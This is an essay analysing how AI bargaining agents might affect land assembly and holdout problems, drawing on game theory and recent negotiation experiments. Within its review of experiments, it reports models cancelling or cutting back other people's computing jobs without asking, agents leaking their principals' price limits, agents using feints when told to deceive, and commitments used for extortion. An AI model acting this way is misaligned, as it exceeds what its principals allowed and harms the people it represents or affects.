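Krier counts fatigue and social awkwardness among the human limits that agents escape. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, escaping them increases a principal's share by making delay less harmful to that principal. Suppose a developer makes the first offer to an owner, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to both sides by 5%. The developer gets about 51%. If an agent cuts the owner's loss to 1% per round, the developer's share falls to about 17%. It returns to about half if the developer's agent also cuts the developer's loss to 1%.

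With several owners, such patience can stop the deal, as in the three-parcel example. An agent can also wait for the neighbours to sell first, checking the land register every morning for a year. But some delays still hurt the principal. If a household needs the money by June, a faithful agent has to take that into account. The principal could tell the agent to act as if time didn't matter, and researchers have started to measure how such prompts affect the price.

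On our street, nine other households stand to gain $50,000 each, and they will know who asked for $750,000. The family at number 7 might give up $30,000 to stay on good terms with them. The value of those good terms is part of the family's surplus, so an agent that ignores it represents the family badly. But the agent will ignore it unless somebody mentions it, and an owner who would be ashamed to demand $750,000 in person may be happy to let software do it.

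Some evidence goes against this worry. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they played through an agent they had programmed. They had to decide in advance, so they couldn't change course midway in response to the other side. An agent is also unlikely to refuse a good offer just because the developer's letter was rude, so some refusals should disappear.

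An agent can also work out how badly the developer needs its principal's plot. It can read planning applications, notice that three unfamiliar companies with the same address have bought the houses next door, and test whether the design would still work without number 7. Secret buying, which kept Disney's early purchases cheap, would become much harder. But sometimes the agent will find that the developer can cheaply build around the house. It should then take the $550,000, because a demand for $750,000 is unlikely to succeed. Owners who overestimate how much the developer needs their plots would therefore hold out less.

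### Instructions that nobody can change

A negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him over $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

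An agent can serve the same purpose. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Economists call this strategic delegation, in which a principal chooses a representative, or the representative's instructions, to change what the other side does. According to Hadfield and Koh, principals in later models often want an agent who is less desperate for a deal than they are. Human agents have their own preferences, but a principal can set an AI agent's preferences quite freely. An owner whose minimum price is $500,000 could enter $700,000 and lock the setting.

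This works only if the developer can see the mandate and believes that it won't change. Otherwise, as Schelling put it, the commitment is "a needless surrender of flexibility". A developer who can't see the mandate makes the same offer as before, and the agent turns it down. Hidden delegation can even leave the person who delegates worse off. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), one player proposed how to split some money and the other could accept or reject. When the responder used a delegate without the proposer observing it, the responder's share fell, because people expected delegates to accept worse offers. Developers may have some reason to expect the same of AI agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, while statistical agents that pursued surplus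 aggressively often refused.

An ordinary AI mandate is also a weak commitment, because the owner can change it from a phone. Schelling saw a similar weakness in the bet, since the seller could pay the third party to cancel it. He suggested several solutions, including an institution with a reputation for never renegotiating. An AI provider could play this role. If it ran thousands of negotiations with the same software, a single exception would show every developer that locked mandates can be changed.

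Telling a language model to hold a position may not be enough either. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to make agents react to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat to spend it on hurting their principal. If the other side then made the burning threat and carried it out, the principal would lose nothing. Further training and splitting the task into separate steps both worked much better than a simple prompt. But the method helps only if the other side believes that the agent has the altered goal.

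Experiments have produced mixed results on whether delegation and commitment prevent deals. *Bargaining through agents* (2000) found that bargaining was substantially less efficient between agents than between principals. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, found almost the opposite for people who could bind themselves. Pairs divided 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder nothing. Responders who could commit first should in theory have demanded 10, but they asked for about half. When both players could commit at the same time, both stayed close to half, and in late rounds almost no money was lost. Without commitments, many deals still failed. A sense of fairness probably kept these people from demanding more. An agent told only to maximise surplus would ask for half only if it expected the other side to insist on half.

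### Two tough mandates

Suppose a developer needs two plots with different owners, and the project's total surplus is 60. Each owner gives an agent a fixed mandate without seeing the other's. An agent with a moderate mandate asks for 20 above its owner's minimum price, and one with a tough mandate asks for 40 above. The developer buys both plots if these two markups total 60 or less, and otherwise buys neither. The table shows one owner's surplus.

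| | Other owner is moderate | Other owner is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate mandate | 20 | 20 |
| Tough mandate | 40 | 0 |

If both owners are moderate, the developer keeps 20. If one is tough, the developer breaks even. If both are tough, they together ask for 80 and the deal fails.

Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An owner does better with a tough mandate if the other owner's is moderate, and with a moderate mandate if the other owner's is tough. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as Miceli's game between two owners who both wait, one choice is better whatever the other player does.

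The project goes ahead if one owner is tough and the other gives way, but two owners in identical positions can't tell which of them should do so. Suppose each chooses at random, and let q be the chance that the other owner is tough. A moderate mandate brings 20 in any case. A tough one brings 40 with probability 1 − q. An owner is willing to randomise only if the two are equally good:

40(1 − q) = 20

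This gives q = 1/2, so each owner is tough half the time. Both are tough in a quarter of the projects, and those projects fail. The owners average 20 each, no more than they would get for certain if both were moderate. The developer's average falls from 20 to 5.

When there are more owners, they lose too. Suppose there are ten owners and the surplus is 220, which leaves room for only one tough demand. Each owner makes a tough demand only one time in ten, but 26% of projects still fail, and the owners average 15.5 instead of 20.

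Real owners may be too optimistic to randomise. An owner who thinks the other is more likely to be moderate than tough will choose a tough mandate, and if both think so, the project is certain to fail. They could save it by tossing a coin for the right to be tough, which would give each owner 30 on average. But an owner who is more than 75% sure that the other will be moderate expects more than 30 from a tough mandate and will refuse the toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain that such optimism can prevent a compromise in the game of chicken even when the players can make binding joint agreements. They add that players may say they expect to win whether or not they believe it.

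Visible mandates avoid the problem if one owner commits first. The other owner's best response is to be moderate, so the project goes ahead and the early owner gets 40. But this gives both owners a reason to hurry. Schelling imagined two people making binding commitments by post, with no sale if each signs before the other's letter arrives. Software delivers the message faster, but it also lets both sides commit sooner. One side may even choose not to see the other's commitment. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an AI that cuts off its own information to show a rival that early commitments won't influence it, and warns that the rival might do the same.

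### Agents that read each other's programs

If agents can inspect each other before they act, a mandate can depend on the other owner's mandate. Suppose both agents run this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, ask for 20. Otherwise, ask for 40." Both ask for 20. Switching to a program that always asks for 40 would leave an owner with nothing, and switching to one that always asks for 20 would still bring 20. This is a program equilibrium, because neither owner can do better by replacing their own program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) observes that early designs that depend on an exact match are fragile. This one is too, because two programs with the same meaning but different wording would both ask for 40.

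Two agents can fail to reach a deal even when each can read the other's program. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for principals who prefer different times. Each principal submits a stubborn program because they expect the other's program to give way to a stubborn opponent, and the meeting never happens. Similarly, an owner whose agent visibly gives way to tough mandates can expect many other owners to give their agents such mandates.

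DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a renegotiation clause. In our example, a tough program would ask for 40, but if the other program also asked for 40 and had the same clause, both would drop to 20. The program still gets 40 against a moderate owner, and it now gets 20 instead of nothing against another tough owner who has the clause. Both owners can therefore be tough without losing the deal, and the developer ends up with 20, as if both had been moderate.

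DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will want to accept renegotiation at least down to the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome, which is 20 here. The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that nobody treats an opponent worse for having the clause. If some agents conceded only to owners who had left the clause out, an owner could do better by omitting it.

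Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for agreements that improve the other outcomes too. In one version of chicken, their players agree in advance on payments and actions that reduce each player's loss in a crash from 9 to 2 and make no other outcome worse. They don't have to agree on who would have won. But this works only if the original game leaves some gains unused. When one of our two owners is tough, they already share the whole 60, so the method can't help them without an outside party.

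Agents would also need to understand the programs they read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models 239 programs and asked whether each program would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would read all nine neighbours' programs correctly only about a third of the time. Newer models are probably better at this, but a language model isn't a short program that others can read. Its owner would have to put the commitment in a small, separate program that controls what the agent can sign. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

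### Would an owner let the developer inspect the minimum price?

If the developer could use the information to lower its offer, a loyal agent should refuse to disclose it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss from disclosure in simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, deposits and sales. An agent following fixed rules won 70% of the surplus that a faithful agent could have obtained. When Liu added one sentence revealing the principal's limit, the agent won nothing, because the scripted counterparty offered exactly that limit. The script was harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit such information. The 17 models that Liu tested revealed their principal's limit at rates ranging from 2% to 80% of negotiations.

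An owner with a high minimum price, however, would like to prove it. In the earlier street example, each household's minimum is either $400,000 or $600,000, and the site is worth $550,000 a house. If the high-minimum households could prove their figure, the developer could pay them slightly more than $600,000 and offer the rest slightly more than $400,000. Nearly every efficient project would then go ahead. The low-minimum households could no longer pass for high-minimum ones, even if they never let anyone inspect their agents.

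An owner's true minimum price can be hard to prove. A firm can show audited accounts for the cost of moving a factory, but a family has no such record of what its garden means to it. Inspecting the family's agent reveals only the figure that somebody typed in. A household that would accept $400,000 can enter $600,000, lock the mandate and invite the developer to look. The agent will then refuse $599,000, so the developer learns what the agent will do but not what the household would accept. Schelling wrote that commitments change the true minimum prices "for all practical purposes". Owners therefore have good reason to show a tough mandate and hide their true minimum price.

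Privacy technology doesn't remove that incentive. Krier suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. They could show that ten limits add up to less than the developer's offer without disclosing any of them, but not that the limits were reported honestly.

Conditional disclosure might help where the facts can be checked. An agent would reveal its principal's figure only to a program that had committed not to use it to push the price down. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reports a 2023 result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that such commitments can sustain efficient outcomes when information is private. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the related example of an AI system that commits to erasing any private information it receives. It also warns that AI systems can use firm commitments for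 extortion and brinkmanship.

### Instant contracts and coalitions

Agents should make contingent contracts much easier to arrange. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to mechanisms such as escrow payments and assurance contracts, which bind each party only if enough others join. A developer's agent could place the money for all ten houses in escrow and release it once all ten owners had signed. If they signed within a minute, nobody could exploit an option that was about to expire, and the last seller would have no advantage.

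AI agents can already write and use simple contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, two language-model agents crossed a board on which each often needed coloured chips that the other held. They could spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract before moving. In one version, software handed over the promised chips automatically, and an agent that couldn't deliver scored zero. Such contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. But each game had only two players, so it didn't test whether contracts could get a whole street of owners to agree. Contingent contracts also don't help when two agents have tough mandates, since the developer in that example already buys both plots or neither.

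A coalition could solve that problem by asking for one price. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition "in a nanosecond" to bargain with a polluting factory. Our two owners could do the same and ask for 50 together, which would leave the developer 10. But they would have to agree on how to divide the 50. If each agent refused to join for less than 30, they would be playing the same game of chicken within the coalition.

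### What the agent is told to maximise

An agent that takes a natural instruction like "Get me the highest price" literally will push for a higher price even if that makes a sale less likely. In the two-owner example, a tough mandate always brings a higher price if there is a sale, so both agents are tough and every project fails. When Liu tested an agent that never conceded, the counterparty walked away in 97% of cases.

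Telling the agent to maximise expected surplus makes it count the failures, which brings the failure rate down to a quarter. It falls further if the owner gains something from the project besides the price. An owner might also run a café across the road that would serve the new residents, for example. If this benefit is worth B, an owner is willing to randomise when

(40 + B)(1 − q) = 20 + B

which gives q = 20/(40 + B).

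| What the agent maximises | Chance that each owner is tough | Projects that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Price, ignoring failed sales | 100% | 100% |
| Expected surplus | 50% | 25% |
| Expected surplus, including a benefit of 10 from the project | 40% | 16% |
| Expected surplus, including a benefit of 40 from the project | 25% | 6% |

All but the first of these instructions have the agent represent its principal faithfully, because the principal's surplus also includes the café. An agent that knows about the house but not the café will bargain harder than is good for its client. A household that sells and moves to another city probably wouldn't benefit from the café, so better wording would soften its agent less.

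The prospect of future dealings can make a party more or less willing to compromise. A music publisher that wants a film-maker's business next year has a reason to compromise now. But Schelling pointed out that a union with many other negotiations ahead can hold firm more convincingly, because a concession in one would weaken its position in the rest. A landowner with plots all over a city may likewise want a reputation for never giving way, and an agent that takes future dealings into account would then be right to let some good projects fail.

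The wording of an agent's instructions changes how it plays as well as what it asks for. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave copies of one model different goals and had them write programs for repeated games. Those told to deceive when it helped them tried the most to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. Those told to avoid deception and exploitation relied more on defending themselves and copying the other side's moves.

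Telling agents to ask for a fair share may not prevent failure either. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) points out that principals can reasonably differ about what is fair and train their systems accordingly, and that those systems may then fail to agree. Suppose one of our two owners thinks both owners and the developer should split the surplus of 60 equally, and asks for 20. The other owns three-quarters of the land and asks for three-quarters of the surplus, or 45. The demands total 65, so the developer walks away.

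## How AI negotiators behave in experiments

When two language models bargain with each other, they nearly always reach a deal. That may not carry over to our street of ten houses, because most experiments with AI negotiators involve only two parties, or let a player who meets a refusal trade with someone else. A tough agent in these tests can lose its own deal, but it can't block a project that nine other owners want.

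### Two agents usually agree, but slowly

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which one language model bought goods from another. The two had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew how strong demand for the goods was and the seller didn't, so a buyer facing strong demand could gain by hiding it. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Their prompts explained how each side earned its profit and how much value would be lost with each round of delay, but not what to offer.

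The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. Leaving delay aside, their deals captured 95.4% of the greatest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the perfectly rational bargainers of economic theory. This delay wasted 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how fast the value shrank. If a tenth of the value disappears each round, for example, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one.

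Liang and Xu treat these delay costs as a stress test, not as an estimate of what firms would lose. Two programs can exchange another offer in seconds, so an extra round would cost a household almost nothing. Extra rounds matter more if each one has to wait for a person, such as an owner who wants to approve every offer.

Some agreements were mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. The strongest models also bargained longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds versus 2.75) and captured more of the surplus. On our street, an agent that sells for $450,000 when its client's minimum price is $500,000 avoids a holdout but fails to represent its client faithfully. As models improve, some of these easy agreements should become sincere refusals.

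Even a 1.1% failure rate can block a project that needs every sale. If each owner's agent failed to reach a deal at that rate, independently of the others, all ten owners on our street would agree about 90% of the time, but on a street of a hundred houses, all would agree only about a third of the time. This assumes that owners bargain no harder when they know the project can't go ahead without them.

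### Patience as a setting

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the side that loses less from delay gets the larger share. An AI agent's principal can choose how patient the agent is, so a household that loses 10% of the value with each round of delay can tell its agent to bargain as though it lost only 2%.

Liang and Xu found that these prompted levels of patience had the most influence on who got the surplus, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. The model's capability, the strength of demand and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%.

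Telling an agent to be as patient as possible isn't always best for the principal, because delay still makes a deal worth less to the principal. Suppose the household could settle for a surplus of 50 now, and a more patient setting would eventually win it 60. If each round of delay reduces the value by 10%, the 60 is worth 54 after one round but just under 49 after two, when the household would have done better to settle at the start. Liang and Xu found that the best patience setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

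The agents in these tests also knew each other's patience settings. A developer's agent has less reason to give way if it can't see the household's setting, just as a commitment doesn't work if it is hidden from the other side.

With one buyer and one seller, a more patient seller mostly took a larger share, and the deal still happened. The same patience could stop a deal that needed several owners to all agree, as in the three-parcel example when the last owner could expect nine-tenths of the gain.

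The choice of model also affected the split, even with the same prompts. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model also did worst as a seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the surplus. Two neighbours using different models could therefore give their agents identical instructions and end up with one tough negotiator and one soft one without intending to.

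### Warm agents, tough agents and stronger models

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries competed by writing instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent met every other in three kinds of negotiation: the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. This produced about 120,000 negotiations, though Liang and Xu give the total as 182,812 in a later version of the study.

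Another language model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning how strongly they told the agent to be friendly and understanding. Warm agents reached agreements more often but got less from the deals they made, while dominant agents got more from theirs. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several terms, warm agents did better overall for their own side because the extra agreements outweighed the smaller gains from each deal.

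Warmth would probably help less on a street where dozens of owners must all agree. A friendly agent accepts a lower price in return for a better chance of a deal, but with that many owners, one agent's friendliness hardly changes the chance, and its principal still gets the lower price. The competition's participants, who wrote the agents' instructions, also had reasons to favor warmth that a faithful advocate would not have, because they earned points for creating joint value, leaving a good impression and finishing quickly.

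In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tested its Claude models as agents trading real goods. Sixty-nine employees told Claude what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and the company gave each employee's agent a budget of $100. The agents then traded in an online marketplace without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

Some employees asked for tough tactics, such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first". This had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference arose because they had also named higher asking prices. If the price in the mandate also matters more than tone when houses are sold, an owner can become a holdout even with a polite agent, as long as the mandate sets a high enough minimum.

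A stronger model made a clearer difference. Anthropic ran extra versions of the market that randomly assigned each employee's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. It also completed about two more deals per person. People with the weaker agent rated their deals as equally fair, which suggests they didn't notice the disadvantage.

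Opus therefore won better prices without losing deals, which counts against the worry that more capable agents must cause more impasses. But the market had over 500 items for sale and dozens of possible buyers. A seller who asked too much for a bicycle lost only that sale, and the buyer could spend the $100 on something else.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested the same idea under more controlled conditions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their tastes and sent an agent to trade with the others. They also ranked ten of the books so that Anthropic could score the results. The agents ordered pairs of books as their principals did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted to read, not because they traded badly.

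When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the model again made more difference than the instructions. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better for their principals. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted a book their principal had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

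An agent that gives way like this could save a project on our street. But it isn't a faithful advocate unless the owner it represents cares about the neighbours, and an owner who found out might well switch to a tougher agent.

### When any partner will do

Three-player experiments are closer to land assembly only if a deal needs all three players. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a deal needed only two. Each player started with ten chips of each colour and knew only their own values for the chips. The players took turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals per game. If both of the other players accepted a proposal, one of them was picked at random to make the trade.

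The study compared 216 people with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with statistical agents. After each response, the statistical agents updated their estimates of how much the other players valued the chips, then proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for themselves. Each group contained only one kind of player. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible surplus and language models up to 62%. The statistical agents achieved 74% to 80% across the versions.

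The language models made modest proposals that their partners usually accepted. The statistical agents asked for more and received many more refusals, but their groups still earned the largest total surplus. A refusal did little harm because there were other partners and more turns.

A tough proposal is much less likely to succeed when everyone has to agree. Suppose each player independently accepts one half the time. If either of two partners will do, the proposal succeeds 75% of the time. If it needs both, it succeeds 25% of the time, and if it needs all ten owners on our street, about 0.1% of the time. So the success of tough agents in the chip game doesn't mean they would do well at land assembly.

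The statistical agents also could not recognise a holdout. They assumed that the other players would accept any swap that left them better off, so they took every refusal as evidence that the chips were worth more to the player who refused. A developer's agent built like this would treat every holdout as a sincere refuser, and would either pay the price demanded or give up.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the same game with three kinds of AI help. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved on the player's behalf. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose on each turn whether to use the help.

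Only the delegate seemed to improve results. Groups that could use it achieved about 62% of the possible surplus, compared with 54% for the unaided groups in the earlier study. The difference is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the fact that three kinds of help were tested. Players who had access to the delegate but didn't use it to make proposals also seemed to do better than unaided players, though the evidence is even weaker. Zhu and colleagues think these players benefited from other people's delegates, which proposed larger swaps that left more for the partner.

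If that is right, AI agents can save deals that would otherwise fail because nobody thinks of a good enough proposal. Some of these gains may disappear if people insist on keeping control. Players preferred the advisor to the delegate by more than two to one, but they changed the advisor's suggested offers about 30% of the time. Groups with the advisor did no better than groups without help.

### One agent for each person, or one for everyone

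In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) asked whether a group does better when each person has an agent or when one agent serves everyone. They tested five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, although not every model took part in every test. In each scenario, people with different aims shared something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's appointments or a group booking, and nobody gave their agents a common goal.

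In all four settings, separate agents produced worse results for the group. The gap was especially wide when researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows what share of the best possible value two Claude models achieved in that setting.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
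| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

Many of the agents did nothing at all, and others spent the budget on jobs they never finished. These failures did not come from holding out for a larger share. As the number of Sonnet 5 agents rose from four to sixteen, the proportion that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or cut back other people's jobs without asking, while Opus 5 never did. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own, and telling it to rank jobs by value, helped a great deal. In groups of four and eight, a team with such a leader did better than a single agent serving everyone.

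One setting resembled the division of a sale price. A group of travellers booked a place to stay and split the price, so if one paid less, someone else had to pay more. The setting also included shared food orders. One person in each group made a request, such as offering to pay more than an even share. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The separate agents often placed the order too early. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it reached that agent before it acted only 47% to 67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the rule.

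Any one of these travellers' agents could complete the booking for everyone, which is almost the opposite of a veto. On our street, a purchase needs ten signatures, so nobody can sell number 7 by mistake. But an agent that never replies would block the project just as one asking for $750,000 would, and the developer might not be able to tell the difference. Some apparent holdouts among AI agents could therefore be stalled agents, which a better offer would not move.

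*Worse Together* doesn't show that a single agent for all ten households would solve the holdout problem the way a merger solved Cournot's. Its single agents did well because they saw every request and set priorities, and no household was trying to get a larger share by refusing to sell.

### When every agent has a veto

The experiment in Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, is the closest to our street example. Three copies of a language model each represented a group, with instructions to get the best payoff for it. One copy publicly asked for a particular plan, another then made a single final offer, and all three voted. If any copy voted no, every group got a fallback payoff. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

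| Plan | Group making the offer | Group making the request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Actually offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback if anyone votes no | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second group's representative asked for a compromise that would have left everyone better off. The first group's representative instead offered a plan that left the second group 9 points worse off than the fallback. The second group's representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. It was a sincere refuser, although someone looking only at the votes might call it a holdout.

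In 60 games with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, the representative who stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the groups agreed on such a plan only 6 times. When Ali reran the games and showed the representative making the offer how many groups would gain from each plan, they agreed on one 31 times. This was no better than chance, since choosing a plan at random would have produced an offer that benefited everyone about half the time.

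Across both versions, the representatives approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone and vetoed all 83 that would have harmed one group. This is weak evidence against holding out, however, because each game had one final proposal, so rejecting a gain could lead only to the fallback, not to a better offer. Ali had also chosen a model that passed a voting test beforehand, and a smaller one that failed the test didn't take part.

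The game shows that loyal agents can miss an efficient deal even when no owner holds out. The failures began with the representative who made the offer, much as some purchases in Winn and McCarter's experiment failed because the buyer offered too little. But the representative was bargaining poorly rather than driving a hard bargain. It tried to get 77 points for the first group and ended up with 41, when the other compromise would have given the group 57. A more capable faithful advocate would have offered that compromise.

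An earlier part of the study compared voting rules using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In 12 games, the groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight plans would benefit everyone. Before the final offer, one representative made an opening offer and the other two replied with counteroffers. Ali ran two versions of each game under each rule, for 24 votes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, each at the expense of one group. When all three representatives had to agree, only 2 passed, and both benefited everyone.

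An agreement rate of 2 in 24 is far below the 98.9% that Liang and Xu found with two parties. We can't blame the vetoes alone, because the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, Liang and Xu's models could keep making new offers, and most of them were newer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that agents who agree easily in pairs will also agree in a larger group where each has a veto.

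The 22 failures may have happened because the representatives didn't work out which plans could pass, rather than because their mandates were tough. Neither of the other two representatives ever used a counteroffer to suggest the compromise that would benefit everyone, but that could fit either explanation. Ali returned to the 12 games played under unanimity and asked the model for new final offers. With the usual instructions, it offered the compromise once. When Ali told it how many groups would gain from each plan and that representatives would vote for a gain and against a loss, it offered the compromise 9 times. An agent determined to hold out would have had little reason to change its offer in response to this information.

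None of these experiments combines several agents who each hold an essential part, private minimum prices and several rounds of haggling. A recent Yale study does not seem to either, since Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes it as a test of which of five leading models does best when two agents bargain. Winn and McCarter's land experiment has all three features, so researchers could rerun it with AI agents in place of the students. They would need to vary the number of owners, tell each agent to maximise its own principal's surplus, and remove the penalty that reduced the value of land its owner had kept.

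### Would training for surplus make agents tougher?

Language models may agree so readily because developers train them to be helpful and pleasant. If so, a company that trained an agent purely to win surplus for its customers could produce a much tougher negotiator, and we could learn little about it from today's results.

Several findings fit this explanation. GPT-4o made modest proposals in the chip game, while the statistical agents asked for more. Liang and Xu cite research by Kirshner and colleagues finding that language models are more inclined to agree than people are. The agents that accepted worse books in Project Swap gave up something their principals wanted in order to help others.

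But some easy agreement probably comes from poor calculation. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest models were the most likely to accept contracts that lost money, even though developers train stronger models to be pleasant too. The models also weren't always accommodating. In Ali's 60 games with Qwen, the representative making the offer chose a plan that would harm another group in 83 of 120 cases, even though that group had just asked for one that would help everyone.

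To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare copies of the same model before and after training it to maximise its own surplus, which none of the experiments described here does. The statistical agents in the chip game are the closest substitute, because their designers built them to pursue their own gain. They asked for more than the language models did and were refused more often, but they created more total surplus. Training that removes some agreeableness might therefore do no harm where agents can easily find other partners.

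The effect would also depend on the negotiations used in training. An agent that practised selling to buyers with many alternatives would learn that high demands lose sales, but one that practised selling the last of three parcels, after the developer had paid for the other two, would learn to ask for 70 when its client would accept 20.

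## Self-assessed prices: declare a value, pay tax on it, sell at it

If the household at number 7 demands $750,000 and the developer refuses, the household keeps its house and the demand has cost it nothing. Under self-assessed valuation, owners who ask for more pay more tax. They declare a price for their property in a public register, pay a yearly tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers that amount. At a tax of 2.5%, a household that declares $500,000 pays $12,500 a year, and one that declares $750,000 pays $18,750. Declaring less saves tax but raises the risk of having to sell the house for less than it is worth to the family.

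The economist Arnold Harberger proposed the rule in 1965 to help developing countries with weak administrations raise revenue, and economists often call it a Harberger tax. The legal scholar Saul Levmore developed it in 1982, also mainly to raise revenue. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016), a draft of an article published in 2017, turned it into a remedy for holdouts. Under this scheme, an owner could exclude only "anyone who does not pay the self-assessed price".

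The impossibility results of Myerson and Satterthwaite and of Mailath and Postlewaite assume that every owner can refuse to sell. With self-assessed prices, owners can refuse only if they have already declared a price that the buyer won't pay.

### Why the right tax makes an honest price the best one

Suppose an owner's minimum price is v. The owner declares a price p, pays a tax of τp, and sells with probability S(p), which falls as the price rises. The owner ends up with p after a sale and keeps a property worth v otherwise, so the expected payoff is

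pS(p) + v(1 − S(p)) − τp

A slightly higher price brings in more money if a sale happens, costs more tax, and makes a sale less likely. These effects balance when

S(p) − τ + (p − v)S′(p) = 0

where S′(p) is the rate at which the chance of a sale changes with the price. If the owner declares exactly v, the last term is zero, because an owner who would have sold at the minimum price loses nothing when the sale falls through. What remains is τ = S(v). An honest declaration is therefore best when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at the honest price. Posner and Weyl give the example of a 30% tax and a 30% chance of sale. Adding $1,000 to the price brings in $300 more on average and costs $300 in tax, so the owner gains nothing by exaggerating.

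The owner declares too much if the tax is lower than S(v) and too little if it is higher. *Ownership of the Means of Production* (Weyl and Zhang, 2016) proves this and explains why. The owner is in effect selling a share S(p) of the property to buyers and buying a share τ back from the government, both at the declared price. The owner therefore wants a high price if the share sold is larger than the share bought, and a low price if it is smaller.

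In this example, an owner will accept no less than $400,000, and the only possible buyer may value the asset at anything from zero to $1 million.

| Tax | Declared price | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $700,000 | 30% |
| 30% | $550,000 | 45% |
| 60% | $400,000 | 60% |
| 80% | $300,000 | 70% |

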